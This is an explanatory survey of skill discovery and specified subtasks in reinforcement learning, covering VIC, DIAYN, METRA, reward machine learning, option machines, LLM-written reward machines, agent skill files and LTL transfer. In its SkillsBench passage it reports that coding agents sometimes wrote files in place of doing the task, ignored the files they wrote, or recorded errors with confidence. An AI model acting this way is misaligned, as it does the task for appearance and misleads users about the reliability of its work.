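An agent can use empowerment to decide where to go by moving toward states that leave it with more choices. This can be a sensible default when there is no task. But Salge and colleagues warn that an agent maximizing empowerment will not seek out a task's goal if that goal has low empowerment, such as a coffee machine at the end of a narrow corridor.

An agent can also use empowerment to learn a set of skills, each of which leads to a recognizably different result. It learns a single policy π(a | s, z), where z is a code that selects the skill. The code might be a number from 1 to 30 or a direction in space. Gregor and colleagues regard learning the skills as part of empowerment itself, because an outcome is useless to an agent that cannot learn to bring it about.

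Their method, variational intrinsic control (VIC), maximizes the mutual information between the code Z and the state S_f in which the skill ends:

I(Z; S_f | s₀) = H(Z | s₀) − H(Z | s₀, S_f)

where s₀ is the starting state. The first term is large when the agent uses many codes, and the second is small when the final state reveals which code it used.

For example, suppose skill 1 always ends in one state, while skills 2 and 3 both end in another. If the agent picks all three equally often, the mutual information is 1.58 − 0.67 ≈ 0.92 bits. If it picks skill 1 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the mutual information is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit. This is the maximum, because the agent effectively has only two different skills.

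### From mutual information to a reward

The second term is hard to calculate because it requires p(z | s₀, s_f), the true probability of each code given the starting and final states, which depends on where every skill tends to end. VIC replaces this probability with a classifier q(z | s₀, s_f) that learns to predict the code.

The average of log p(z | s₀, s_f) minus the average of log q(z | s₀, s_f) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Therefore

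I(Z; S_f | s₀) ≥ H(Z | s₀) + E[log q(z | s₀, s_f)]

The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. A better classifier brings the bound closer to the true mutual information, and better skills raise the bound. The agent can therefore improve both in turn:

1. Sample a code z from the current distribution p(z | s₀).
2. Follow π(a | s, z) until the policy chooses a special action that ends the skill.
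3. Train the classifier to predict z from the starting and final states.
4. Give the policy a reward of log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀), and update it with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Make the code more likely in future if the reward was high.

With 30 equally likely codes and logarithms to base 2, the policy's reward is about log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 when the classifier gives the right code a probability near 1. The reward is 0 when that probability is 1/30, the chance level, and about −5.1 when it is 0.001. A skill therefore gets a high reward when it ends somewhere that the other 29 skills rarely do.

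Gregor and colleagues tested this with 30 equally likely codes in a grid where the agent was pushed in a random direction after 20% of its steps. Each learned skill took the agent to its own small area. The method worked with simple function approximation but failed with neural networks until they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed.

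Rewarding skills through a classifier also discouraged exploration. When a skill reaches a new state, the classifier is likely to guess wrong because it has never seen that state, so the agent receives a low reward and learns to avoid it. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) identifies the same penalty. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues describes a later method, DISDAIN, that counters the penalty with a bonus for novelty.

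Gregor and colleagues' own remedy was a second algorithm that did not use separate codes. A network learns to infer each action from the final observation, and it can learn this even from random behaviour. In a 25 × 25 four-rooms grid without noise, the agent learned paths that went straight through the doorways and ended almost uniformly across the cells it could reach. Its average empowerment was 6.0 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), equivalent to about 403 states. Adding two randomly moving objects that did not affect the agent left its empowerment unchanged.

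### A reward at every step

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, adapted the idea to simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, differs from VIC in three ways. The classifier looks at every state the skill visits, which gives the agent a reward at each step. The codes stay equally likely throughout training. Each skill also receives a bonus for acting as randomly as it can without becoming hard to recognize. Together, these choices maximize

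H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

where the last term is the entropy of the actions within a skill. The reward for skill z in state s is log q(z | s) − log p(z), with the action bonus added separately.

Keeping the codes equally likely solves a problem with step 5 of VIC. A skill that is easy to recognize early in training earns more reward, so the agent practises it more and it becomes even easier to recognize, while the other skills get no chance to improve. On the HalfCheetah robot, Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills, while DIAYN kept practising all its skills.

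Without any task reward, DIAYN taught HalfCheetah to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks. A high-level policy then learned to choose among the skills in two harder tasks. It chose a skill every 10 steps for HalfCheetah jumping hurdles, and every 100 steps for the four-legged robot visiting five waypoints in order. In both tasks, it outperformed three methods without a hierarchy.

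The bonus for random actions also favors skills whose territories meet at bottleneck states. On a grid, an agent near the border between two skills' territories must avoid moves that cross it, so its actions become less random. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the objective is therefore higher for divisions with short borders. With two skills in the two-room grid, a division at the doorway has a border one cell wide, while a division into top and bottom halves has one about ten cells wide. The best pair of skills would therefore wander around one room each. Their territories would meet at the doorway, whereas a bottleneck method would make the doorway the goal of an option.

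### Skills that barely move

Mutual information depends on whether outcomes differ, not on how far apart they are. Suppose an agent with five codes starts at the centre of a room. Its skills could end in the starting cell and the four cells around it. A classifier that sees the final cell can identify every code, so the agent earns log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the maximum for five codes. Skills that led to the far corners of both rooms would earn no more. In a robot with continuous joints, slightly different poses could be enough to identify the code.

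Eysenbach and colleagues recognized this problem and meant their bonus for random actions to address it. Two skills that act randomly in neighbouring cells will often enter each other's cells, so they have to move apart to remain distinguishable. But Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that methods based on mutual information still often produce simple, static skills that cover little of the environment.

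Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(s, z), the joint distribution of states and codes, and p(s)p(z), what that distribution would be if states and codes were independent. METRA instead uses the Wasserstein distance between the two, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving probability farther takes more work. The distance between two states is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. Unlike a comparison of pixels, this distance is also meaningful for camera images.

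To make the objective practical, METRA learns a map φ that gives each state a position in a space with few dimensions. Neighbouring states may be at most 1 apart on the map, so no two states are further apart there than the number of steps between them. The code z is a direction on the map. Park and colleagues simplify the Wasserstein objective to the expected value of φ(s_T) · z, where s_T is the final state and the dot multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds the results. If the codes average to zero and do not depend on the starting state, this equals the expected sum of the rewards

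r(s, z, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

over all the steps of the episode. The agent earns reward for moving across the map in the direction that its code specifies.

The two-room grid shows the difference. Suppose the agent starts in the doorway and has two codes, +1 and −1. One possible map assigns each cell in the right-hand room its distance in steps from the doorway, and each cell in the left-hand room the negative of that distance. If one skill steps one cell to the right and the other steps one cell to the left, each earns a total of 1. If the two skills instead walk to far corners of their rooms, each earns 7. Both pairs of skills have a mutual information of exactly 1 bit.

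This reward has the same form as the eigenoption reward e(s′) − e(s), but METRA learns its map along with the skills instead of calculating it from a graph. In each round, the agent samples codes, follows each one for a whole episode and stores the experience. It then adjusts the map so that movements in it line up with the codes the agent was following, with a penalty when the map places neighbouring states more than 1 apart. Finally, it trains the policy on the new rewards.

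Because the map has few dimensions, it has to represent the changes that take the most steps to make, such as crossing the floor, and leaves out most leg positions. An agent rewarded for reaching any new state can instead spend its time trying new joint angles. In Park and colleagues' experiments, methods that use such rewards failed to cover the possible positions of a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. METRA was the first method to learn varied ways of moving from camera images alone, without a task reward, for both a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid.

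### Whether distance is the reason

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, accept these results but explain them differently. METRA's theory requires every pair of neighbouring states to be at most 1 apart on the map, but its algorithm uses a single penalty for all the pairs, which in effect limits only their average squared distance. Some steps can be longer than 1 if others are shorter, so distance on the map matches the number of steps between states less closely than the theory suggests.

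Zheng and colleagues show that, with this average limit, learning the map is approximately the same as maximizing a lower bound on mutual information:

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − E[log E exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)]

The first term measures how well a movement matches its own code, and the second subtracts how well it matches codes z′ drawn at random. METRA's policy receives only the first term as its reward, and omitting the second encourages exploration.

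Suppose the codes are +1 and −1, and a skill moves a distance v in the right direction. The full expression gives a reward of v − log cosh v, which is about 0.82 bits for v = 1 and 0.996 bits for v = 3, and can never exceed 1 bit. Once the movement is easy to recognize, going further barely increases the reward. METRA's reward is v, so going three times as far triples it.

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It learns the map by maximizing the bound directly and trains the policy to predict and maximize future movement across it. On six continuous control tasks, CSF performed about as well as METRA, both at exploring and when a high-level policy used the skills for new tasks. These results are good evidence that a method can explore widely without an explicit Wasserstein objective. They do not show that the original mutual-information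 reward is enough, because CSF also leaves out the term that discourages large movements.

### Choices that remain

The designer still has to choose which differences between states should count. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) groups recent methods by how they measure distance: the number of steps between states, how hard a change is to control, or how different two states are when described in language. The choice affects which skills emerge. According to Klissarov and colleagues, an agent that receives more credit for changes that are hard to control learns to manipulate objects that a robot rewarded for covering ground might ignore. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to reweight the reward to reflect human preferences.

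Going as far as possible is not always desirable either. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes a variant of METRA's reward,

r = 1 / (1 + σ‖φ(s′) − φ(s) − z‖²)

where σ is a positive constant. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the movement on the map equals the code exactly, so the agent gains nothing by overshooting. A code can then specify the size of a movement as well as its direction.

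Skill discovery methods must also choose which skills to practise. DIAYN made every code equally likely because VIC's learned distribution collapsed, and METRA also samples codes without regard to how well the agent has learned them. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) criticizes this uniform sampling for overlooking the relation between the skills and the policy as it learns. Its alternative takes into account regret, a measure of how far performance falls short of what is possible.

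Skills also have to be predictable if an agent is to plan with them. DADS, another method in Klissarov and colleagues' survey, replaces the classifier with two models of the next state, one that knows the code and one that does not. The reward is

log q(s′ | s, z) − log q(s′ | s)

The agent gets more reward for a skill when the skill's effect is easy to predict from its code but hard to predict without it. When the agent later receives a task, it can use the model that predicts effects from codes to plan a sequence of skills.

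In most of these methods, a skill can start in any state and runs for a fixed number of steps, so when it ends doesn't depend on the environment, unlike an option that ends at a doorway. The agent also usually finishes learning its skills before it receives a task. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove that skills based on mutual information cannot include the best policy for every possible reward. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the agent, Wayfarer, instead learns its options while playing for the game's reward, so the choices it makes for the task determine the experience it learns options from.

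Researchers have also applied the objective outside robotics and games. *UpSkill* (2026) trains a language model to give recognizably different answers to the same problem when it is given different codes. The paper connects this mutual information with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, since extra attempts help little if they all repeat the same mistake.

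## Methods that are partly specified and partly learned

A designer who writes a reward machine for the office grid decides which events to name, how to detect them and in what order they must happen, whereas one who uses DIAYN or METRA makes none of these decisions. In many other methods, the designer makes some of these decisions and the agent learns the rest.

Klissarov and colleagues sort discovery methods by whether the structure comes from the agent's own experience, a fixed dataset, or a foundation model (a large pretrained model, such as a language model). The table instead groups methods by what people still have to supply.

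| People supply | The agent or a model works out |
|---|---|
| Names for events and a way to detect them | The order of the steps |
| The same, plus rules for what each step requires and changes | The order of the steps, by planning |
| An order of named steps | How to carry out each step |
| Demonstrations | Where each step ends and how to carry it out |
| A sentence describing the task | The events, their order and often the detectors |

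### Inferring a reward machine from experience

Suppose the designer of the office grid supplies the propositions and the labelling function but no reward machine. The agent can tell when it has reached coffee, mail or the office, but not which of these matter. It has to infer the machine from traces, which are lists of the propositions that were true after each step.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues divide traces into successes, failures and unfinished attempts. A machine fits the traces if it ends in an accepting state on every success, in a rejecting state on every failure, and in neither kind of state on every unfinished attempt. Many machines will fit, including one that memorizes each trace, so the learner looks for the one with the fewest states.

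Take three short traces from the office grid:

- coffee, nothing, nothing, office: success;
- nothing, nothing, office: unfinished;
- coffee, nothing, nothing: unfinished.

A machine with only a starting, an accepting and a rejecting state can't fit all three traces. To accept the successful trace, it would need an edge from the starting state to the accepting state for coffee, an empty cell or the office. The second trace rules out the office and the empty cell, and the third rules out coffee. A machine with a fourth state can fit every trace, because coffee can lead to the new state and the office can lead from there to the accepting state.

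The method starts with the three-state machine without any edges. Whenever the machine misclassifies how an episode ended, the agent adds that episode's trace to its examples, and a logic-programming system searches for a new machine. The system adds a state only if no machine of the current size fits the examples. Between searches, the agent trains options for the edges of the current machine.

A preference for small machines can remove a necessary step. Suppose the only coffee is in a corridor that every route to the office passes through. No trace reaches the office without coffee, so the smallest machine that fits the traces is "reach the office". Fetching coffee is part of the task's definition, but this can't be inferred from the traces. An agent with this machine does well in that building and fails in any building where the coffee is out of the way. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn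 that methods like theirs may overgeneralize when events depend on one another in time. They collect traces from several maps for each task, which makes such coincidences less likely.

The agent's competence can also bias the data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* points out that an agent may collect successes along only one path and miss the failures and unfinished attempts that would reveal the reward machine's other states. The method therefore adds traces generated from the machine it has already learned.

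Some learners look for a machine that predicts the next label well rather than the smallest machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared both kinds on a crafting task with two stages, making a bucket and then filling it with milk. Their method, which looks for the smallest machine, found one with four states and three edges in 3.2 seconds. JIRP, another learner of this kind, found the same machine in 17.1 seconds. DeepSynth, a predictive learner, took over five minutes, and its machines averaged 13 states and 93 edges. In the crafting world, any event can happen at almost any time, so a machine built to predict the next event mostly records sequences that occurred by chance.

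### Learning machines that call other machines

Searching for the smallest machine becomes slow as the number of states grows. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues keep each search small by using the hierarchies described earlier, so that a new machine can call machines the agent has already learned. The designer supplies a set of tasks and the level of each. The machine for a level 1 task calls no others. Once the agent does well enough on every task at one level, it starts on the next level.

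Learning a useful single machine for the book task was infeasible within the two-hour limit, but learning a hierarchical version that reused machines took at most a few minutes. Learning all the machines for the crafting world took 17 to 27 minutes on average, depending on the map.

The earlier options also helped the agent find its first successes on harder tasks. In a four-rooms map with lava, collecting enough successful traces for the milk task took 128 times as many episodes with primitive actions as with options learned at level 1. The benefit was small on maps where the agent could easily encounter the right events by chance.

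A larger library slows learning because each new search has to cover more machines that could be called. Learning in the crafting world was five to seven times faster when only the machines that a task needed were available.

The options this process produces have readable goals, since each goal is a formula in the designer's vocabulary. But the vocabulary limits what the agent can discover. For example, the agent can't learn separate options for two coffee machines that share one label.

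*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) learns the labelling function along with the reward machine, rather than requiring it in advance. The method expresses the problem as logical constraints, for example that two particular paths must lead to different machine states, and uses a general-purpose solver to find labels and transitions that satisfy them. The labels are only numbers, so anyone reading the machine has to work out what each one stands for.

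### Plans and recipes

A designer who knows how events depend on one another can let a planner work out their order. *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan et al., 2019) requires the designer to describe each high-level action by its preconditions and effects. In the office grid, "get coffee" has no preconditions, and its effect is that the agent has coffee. "Deliver coffee" requires the agent to have coffee, and its effect is that the coffee has been delivered. Given the goal "coffee delivered", a planner finds that the agent must get the coffee first, and the method converts this plan into a reward machine.

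If the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, the planner can leave the order of the two pickups open, and the reward machine then has a state for each reachable set of completed actions. The high-level policy may choose only options that advance the machine. Agents with options trained beforehand on small tasks reached good policies on new tasks in very few training steps. The designer doesn't have to write a new machine for each task, because the same description of the actions works for every goal.

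In the opposite arrangement, the designer specifies the order of the steps and the agent learns how to carry out each one. *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines* (den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2022) uses a pie recipe as an example: mix the ingredients until smooth, fill the pie plate, bake until golden, then either make a topping or take one from the pantry.

An option machine works like a reward machine, but instead of rewards it outputs the names of the options the agent may run. In a recipe, for example, the only permitted option is "mix" until the event "smooth" occurs. After the event "golden", the agent may choose between "make topping" and "pantry topping". The designer supplies the recipe and a detector for the events, but each option's policy starts out random.

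The environment's reward defines the task, and the recipe is only guidance. Following the recipe may not produce a tasty pie, because baking takes more knowledge than a recipe contains. The agent learns the rest by training every option on the reward, and an option's name determines only when it may run.

Training gets difficult when the agent switches options during one stage of the recipe. Suppose it starts making a topping, gives up and fetches one from the pantry. When the event "topping applied" occurs, the agent has to decide which option to credit. Den Hengst and colleagues assign all the experience from that stage to the last option that ran, so here they would train only "pantry topping" on it.

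Because the options have names, an agent can combine them under a new recipe without further training. *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines (EA)*, a short version of the paper, reports results from 1,000 test episodes on new tasks. When following the instructions always led to a high reward, option machines with a fixed ranking of the options scored 0.90. Policy sketches, an earlier method in which the designer lists only the subtasks' names, in order, scored 0.03. When following the instructions sometimes led to a low reward, the scores were 0.60 and 0.09. Option machines also beat reward machines when agents trained on several tasks at once.

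The designers could add a small reward for completing each stage, but found that they should not use it when the instructions were incomplete. This fits the distinction between definitional and instrumental steps. If completing a stage doesn't guarantee success, rewarding it can lead the agent to pursue that stage at the expense of the task.

Both of these methods still require someone to build the event detector. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) keeps the tasks as reward machines but learns the detector, called the labelling function, from trajectories that people have labelled by hand. The designer specifies the task structure, and the agent generalizes the meanings of its terms from the labelled examples.

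### Recovering subgoals from demonstrations

People can also show the agent what to do without naming any steps. In the Google study *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues found subgoals inside a network trained only to predict the next action.

The demonstrations came from expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls. One version used a grid world and the other a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or subgoal labels. The researchers trained a sequence model on these recordings, much as language models are trained on text, and then froze its weights.

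A model can predict the next action more easily if it infers where the demonstrator is heading. Simple classifiers trained on the grid-world network's activations could identify the current subgoal, which confirmed that the network represented it. The classifiers became more accurate as the network processed more of the path.

They then tried to steer the network. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at a middle layer:

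e ← e + Ue

The researchers trained one controller per subgoal using the true labels, and could then make the network head for any chosen colour. By switching controllers in the right order, they got it to solve tasks that were longer than the demonstrations and combined the subgoals in new orders.

The next step was to do without the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce the controllers itself. At each step t, it proposes a code z̃ₜ and a switching value βₜ between 0 and 1, and combines the proposal with the previous code:

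zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

The old code stays in use while β is near 0, and the network keeps heading for the same place, but when β is near 1 the new code replaces the old one. β therefore acts as a learned termination function. The metacontroller turns the current code into a matrix U.

During this stage, the metacontroller sees the whole recording, including the future. It could therefore cheat by passing on each upcoming action. To discourage this, the training objective adds a cost for information to the usual prediction error:

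Σₜ [−log p(aₜ | past observations, codes) + α · KL(proposal at t ‖ standard normal)]

The second term grows as the distribution of proposed codes departs from a fixed default. When β is near 0, the proposal has no effect, so the metacontroller can leave it at the default without making the predictions worse. Sending one informative code at the start of each subgoal and holding it therefore improves the predictions with the smallest increase in the second term.

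The metacontroller learned to do this. Its switching values settled close to 0 or 1, although the objective did not require this, and the switches lined up almost perfectly with the demonstrator's changes of subgoal.

Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on longer tasks that recombined the subgoals, with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that uses future information with a policy that chooses codes based only on past activations. The policy chooses a new code only when the switch fires, so it makes a few decisions, while an ordinary agent would make one at every step. They call this internal reinforcement learning.

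The method reached a high success rate in both environments, while none of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million episodes. Ordinary fine-tuning of the sequence model failed because randomly varying single actions succeeded only about once in a million attempts. CompILE, an earlier method for finding subtasks in demonstrations, also failed.

Two other baselines help explain the result. In one, the metacontroller had to switch at every step. It often succeeded at first because its codes were good enough for exploration, but it did not improve because, with so many decisions per episode, training could not identify which ones had led to the reward. In the other, the researchers trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the sequence model. For most values of α, the metacontroller switched once at the beginning and never again, much like the option-critic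 agents that ended up with a single option that never terminated. Freezing appears to matter because the sequence model has already organized its activations around subgoals, so a little information at the right moment improves its predictions a lot.

Kobayashi and colleagues built every task as a sequence of coloured locations, so the demonstrators were already pursuing subgoals that the researchers had chosen. The method recovered that sequence from their behaviour. This shows that an agent can recover a designer's division of a task without labels, but not that it would find a good division in recordings with no such structure. The method also cannot distinguish what a task requires from what demonstrators do out of habit. If every demonstrator had stopped at a window on the way to the coffee machine, the method could have learned "go to the window" as an option too. Kobayashi and colleagues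 advise caution because the experiments were so controlled.

### Specifications written by language models

A person can also describe a task in ordinary language and let a language model write the formal version. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o a description of the task and an image of the environment. GPT-4o writes a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticizes the draft over several rounds, and a person can also check it.

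The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction in place of an arbitrary state number. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, so experience with one helps with the other. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved, without further training, a third task that combined familiar subtasks.

In three difficult grid worlds with locked doors and hidden keys, agents with the generated machines came close to the maximum reward, while the baselines made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, although the environment rewarded only the diamond. Each result averages just three runs, but the gaps were very large.

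In a test of how often language models write correct specifications, open models of various sizes wrote them for 1,000 tasks. Larger models did better, and some were better at writing the machine than the labelling code. Another language model judged the results, so the scores are less certain than those from a formal check.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) formally compared machines written by a language model with machines written by an expert. The model wrote both the propositions and the machine for 12 tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 runs, its machine was equivalent to the expert's, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were equivalent. However, the commands, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", left little room for misunderstanding.

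Detecting the events was harder, because code for a labelling function usually needs the environment's internal state, which a robot with a camera cannot access. Parac and colleagues therefore used a vision-language model to label the images. Its labels are sometimes wrong, so their agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming it knows the current one.

Suppose the detector reports an open drawer in 90% of the images where the drawer is open and 10% of those where it is closed, and the drawer has a 5% chance of opening at any step. After one report of an open drawer, the probability that it really has opened is

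0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so the agent waits for more evidence. If the drawer is still locked, its chance of opening is 0, and the agent can ignore the report entirely.

The table gives success rates for four robot-arm tasks. Experts wrote the machines that the agents used in these experiments, so the figures show only the effect of labelling errors.

| Task | Trusting every label | Tracking probabilities | Correct labels |
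|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Tracking probabilities kept bad labels from hurting performance in three of the tasks. The exception was the only task that required detecting a closed drawer and window, which the vision model did least reliably. Agents still did much better with a reward machine than when the vision model judged the task as a whole. With whole-task judgments, they succeeded at putting the cube in the drawer at most 6% of the time.

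The method still needs some human labels, because the agent needs the detector's error rate. So for short, clear commands, models can already do most of the designer's writing, but someone has to check that the words match the camera images.

Language models can also supply rewards without writing a reward machine. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe Motif, which has a language model choose between two stretches of behaviour and trains a reward model on the choices. A later method, MaestroMotif, uses this kind of feedback to design skills. A reward learned this way can cover behaviour that is hard to define in code, but a person can't inspect it step by step as they can a reward machine.

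### Human-written and self-written skill files

Developers of language-model agents use "skill" to mean a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that the agent can read while it works. Unlike a learned option, a skill of this kind has no policy or termination function of its own, and the model's weights don't change. But it packages a procedure for reuse, and researchers have compared skills written by people with those agents wrote for themselves.

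*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from fields such as software engineering, finance and natural science, each with an automatic test of the result. Giving agents human-written files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. On three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own files and then solve the task using only those.

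| Agent and model | Pass rate without files | Change with human-written files | Change with self-written files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents would have done better if they had written no files. Sometimes they never opened the files they had written, and sometimes they wrote files instead of working on the task. When they did use the files, these could contain errors stated with confidence.

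The comparison favours people in two ways. The human authors drew on experience of the field, while the agent had to produce its files from scratch. The researchers also dropped tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which probably inflates the average benefit.

*FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment tasks, gives a similar explanation for weak self-written files. The agent had to work out what was worth recording, write it down, reload it and still finish the original task within 12 turns. It also relied on instructions that nobody had tested. The benchmark did not examine whether the files would become useful if agents kept and corrected them over many tasks.

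Other studies suggest that they would. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent also tests and manages its files. The files it wrote worked better than having none, but worse than human-written ones. *OpenSkill* (2026) adds a verification step and knowledge from outside sources. On SkillsBench tasks, it reached 43.6% with one model and 42.1% with another, compared with 44.5% and 44.8% for human-written files.

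*Skill∞* (2026) optimized its files automatically, starting from a generic one. With the optimized files, the agent passed 60.7% of SkillsBench tests, compared with 56.4% with human-written files and 45.5% with no files. With files it wrote itself without this optimization, the same agent passed 42.9%, again worse than with none. The gap in the first experiments therefore seems to have come less from who wrote the files than from whether anyone had tested and revised them.

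## How specified subtasks generalize to new tasks

An option machine can follow a new recipe without further training because the recipe refers to options by name. LTL formulas offer the same advantage on a larger scale. A new formula is usually a new arrangement of propositions the agent already knows, so it may need only policies the agent already has. If there are nine kinds of object, an agent with one policy for reaching each kind can perform 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 tasks of the form "visit these five kinds in this order". Performing a new task with no further learning is called zero-shot transfer.

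The formula specifies the steps that define the new task, and the policies learned on earlier tasks contain the knowledge needed to carry them out, such as which doorway leads to the office. Transfer fails when an old policy does something the new formula forbids.

### Recombining three policies

Suppose an agent has learned the policies "reach a", "reach b" and "avoid c", and its new task is to reach b, then a, avoiding c throughout:

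◇(b ∧ ◇a) ∧ □¬c

This formula has the same form as the coffee task, with b in place of the coffee, a in place of the office and c in place of the decorations. The agent needs one policy for reaching b and another for reaching a, each while avoiding c. If it learned both policies in episodes that penalized c, it can run them one after the other, even if it has never practised that order.

Now suppose the agent learned "reach b" with no penalty for c. On an open grid, the agent is at (0, 0), c is at (2, 0) and b is at (4, 0). The straight route takes 4 steps and the shortest detour takes 6. With a reward of 1 at b and γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the policy takes the straight route through c. The separate "avoid c" policy doesn't help, because the agent can follow only one policy at a time, and it can avoid c by standing still, without ever reaching b.

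A filter could block any move into c. But when it blocks the agent at (1, 0), the agent has to choose another action using values learned as if c were open. By those values, stepping back to (0, 0) is as good as stepping sideways to (1, 1), since both cells are 4 steps from b. The agent could therefore move back and forth between (1, 0) and (0, 0) indefinitely. To be reliable, it must either decline the task or learn to reach b while avoiding c as a single task.

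### Matching old options to new edges

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) takes the cautious approach. In its example, an agent that has learned one policy for collecting an axe and another for collecting wood can combine them to collect the axe and then the wood. But if the task forbids touching wood before the agent has the axe, its usual route to the axe may break that rule.

The method starts with policies learned for a set of training formulas. It runs each policy many times from every starting state and records which edge of the reward machine the policy triggers. This produces a set of options, each labelled with the condition that holds while it runs, the condition that holds when it ends, and its probability of success from each state.

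For a new formula, the agent builds the reward machine and deletes every edge that no option matches. It then looks for paths to success and runs the option most likely to advance along one of them. If an option fails to advance the machine, the agent discards it and tries the next, stopping when none remain.

Under the strict matching rule, an option matches only if everything its two conditions allow is compatible with the new edge. Under the relaxed rule, some overlap is enough, as long as the option cannot cause an irrecoverable failure. In the example above, the unconstrained "reach b" option has the running condition "not b", which allows c, so it doesn't match under either rule. An option with the running condition "neither b nor c" would match.

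Liu and colleagues tested the method on 19 × 19 maps with nine kinds of object. After training on 50 formulas, the agent completed over 90% of 500 new ones and never broke a constraint. Under the strict rule, most failures occurred because the reward machine had no path left. Under the relaxed rule, the agent more often ran out of safe options partway through.

One baseline was the method from *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), which trains a single policy that takes the formula itself as input. In this test, the baseline broke constraints about as often as an agent acting at random. However, it had learned from the same 50 formulas, whereas Vaezipoor and colleagues designed it for sets of up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks.

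Liu and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot in simulation to take a book to desk A and juice to desk B. Without further training, the real robot could carry out eight new deliveries, such as taking both items to desk A. It declined two other tasks, one of which prohibited touching the juice before reaching desk A, because none of its options guaranteed that it would comply.

### Training on sequences of things to reach and avoid

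*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains one policy to reach some things while avoiding others. The policy takes the current observation and a sequence of pairs, each listing what to reach next and what to avoid meanwhile. The recombined task becomes (reach b, avoid c), then (reach a, avoid c).

The training tasks are random sequences rather than formulas. The agent receives 1 for completing a sequence, −1 for triggering something it should avoid, and 0 otherwise. Training starts with single propositions and moves on to longer sequences with more to avoid.

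When the agent receives a formula, it converts the formula into an automaton, lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and follows the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose the task is to reach green or yellow without entering blue. If blue zones surround the green one, the sequence for yellow should have a higher value, so the agent goes to yellow. The policy also takes later steps into account. If the agent has to visit blue and then green, it can choose the blue zone closer to green.

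Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters, ZoneEnv has a simulated robot that drives between coloured zones, and FlatWorld is a plane on which zones can overlap. They compared it with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, which learns policies for single propositions and searches the automaton for a way to combine them. The table gives success rates averaged over the complex test formulas.

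| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, 5 formulas | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, 6 formulas | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| FlatWorld, 5 formulas | 59% | 58% | 97% |

DeepLTL also found shorter routes. It took 7 to 12 steps on average for the LetterWorld tasks, compared with 10 to 26 for GCRL-LTL.

### One subgoal at a time

A policy that receives whole sequences can struggle when a new task is longer than any it trained on. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which avoids this problem by giving the policy only the current reach-avoid pair. The method treats a twelve-step task as twelve short tasks in a row.

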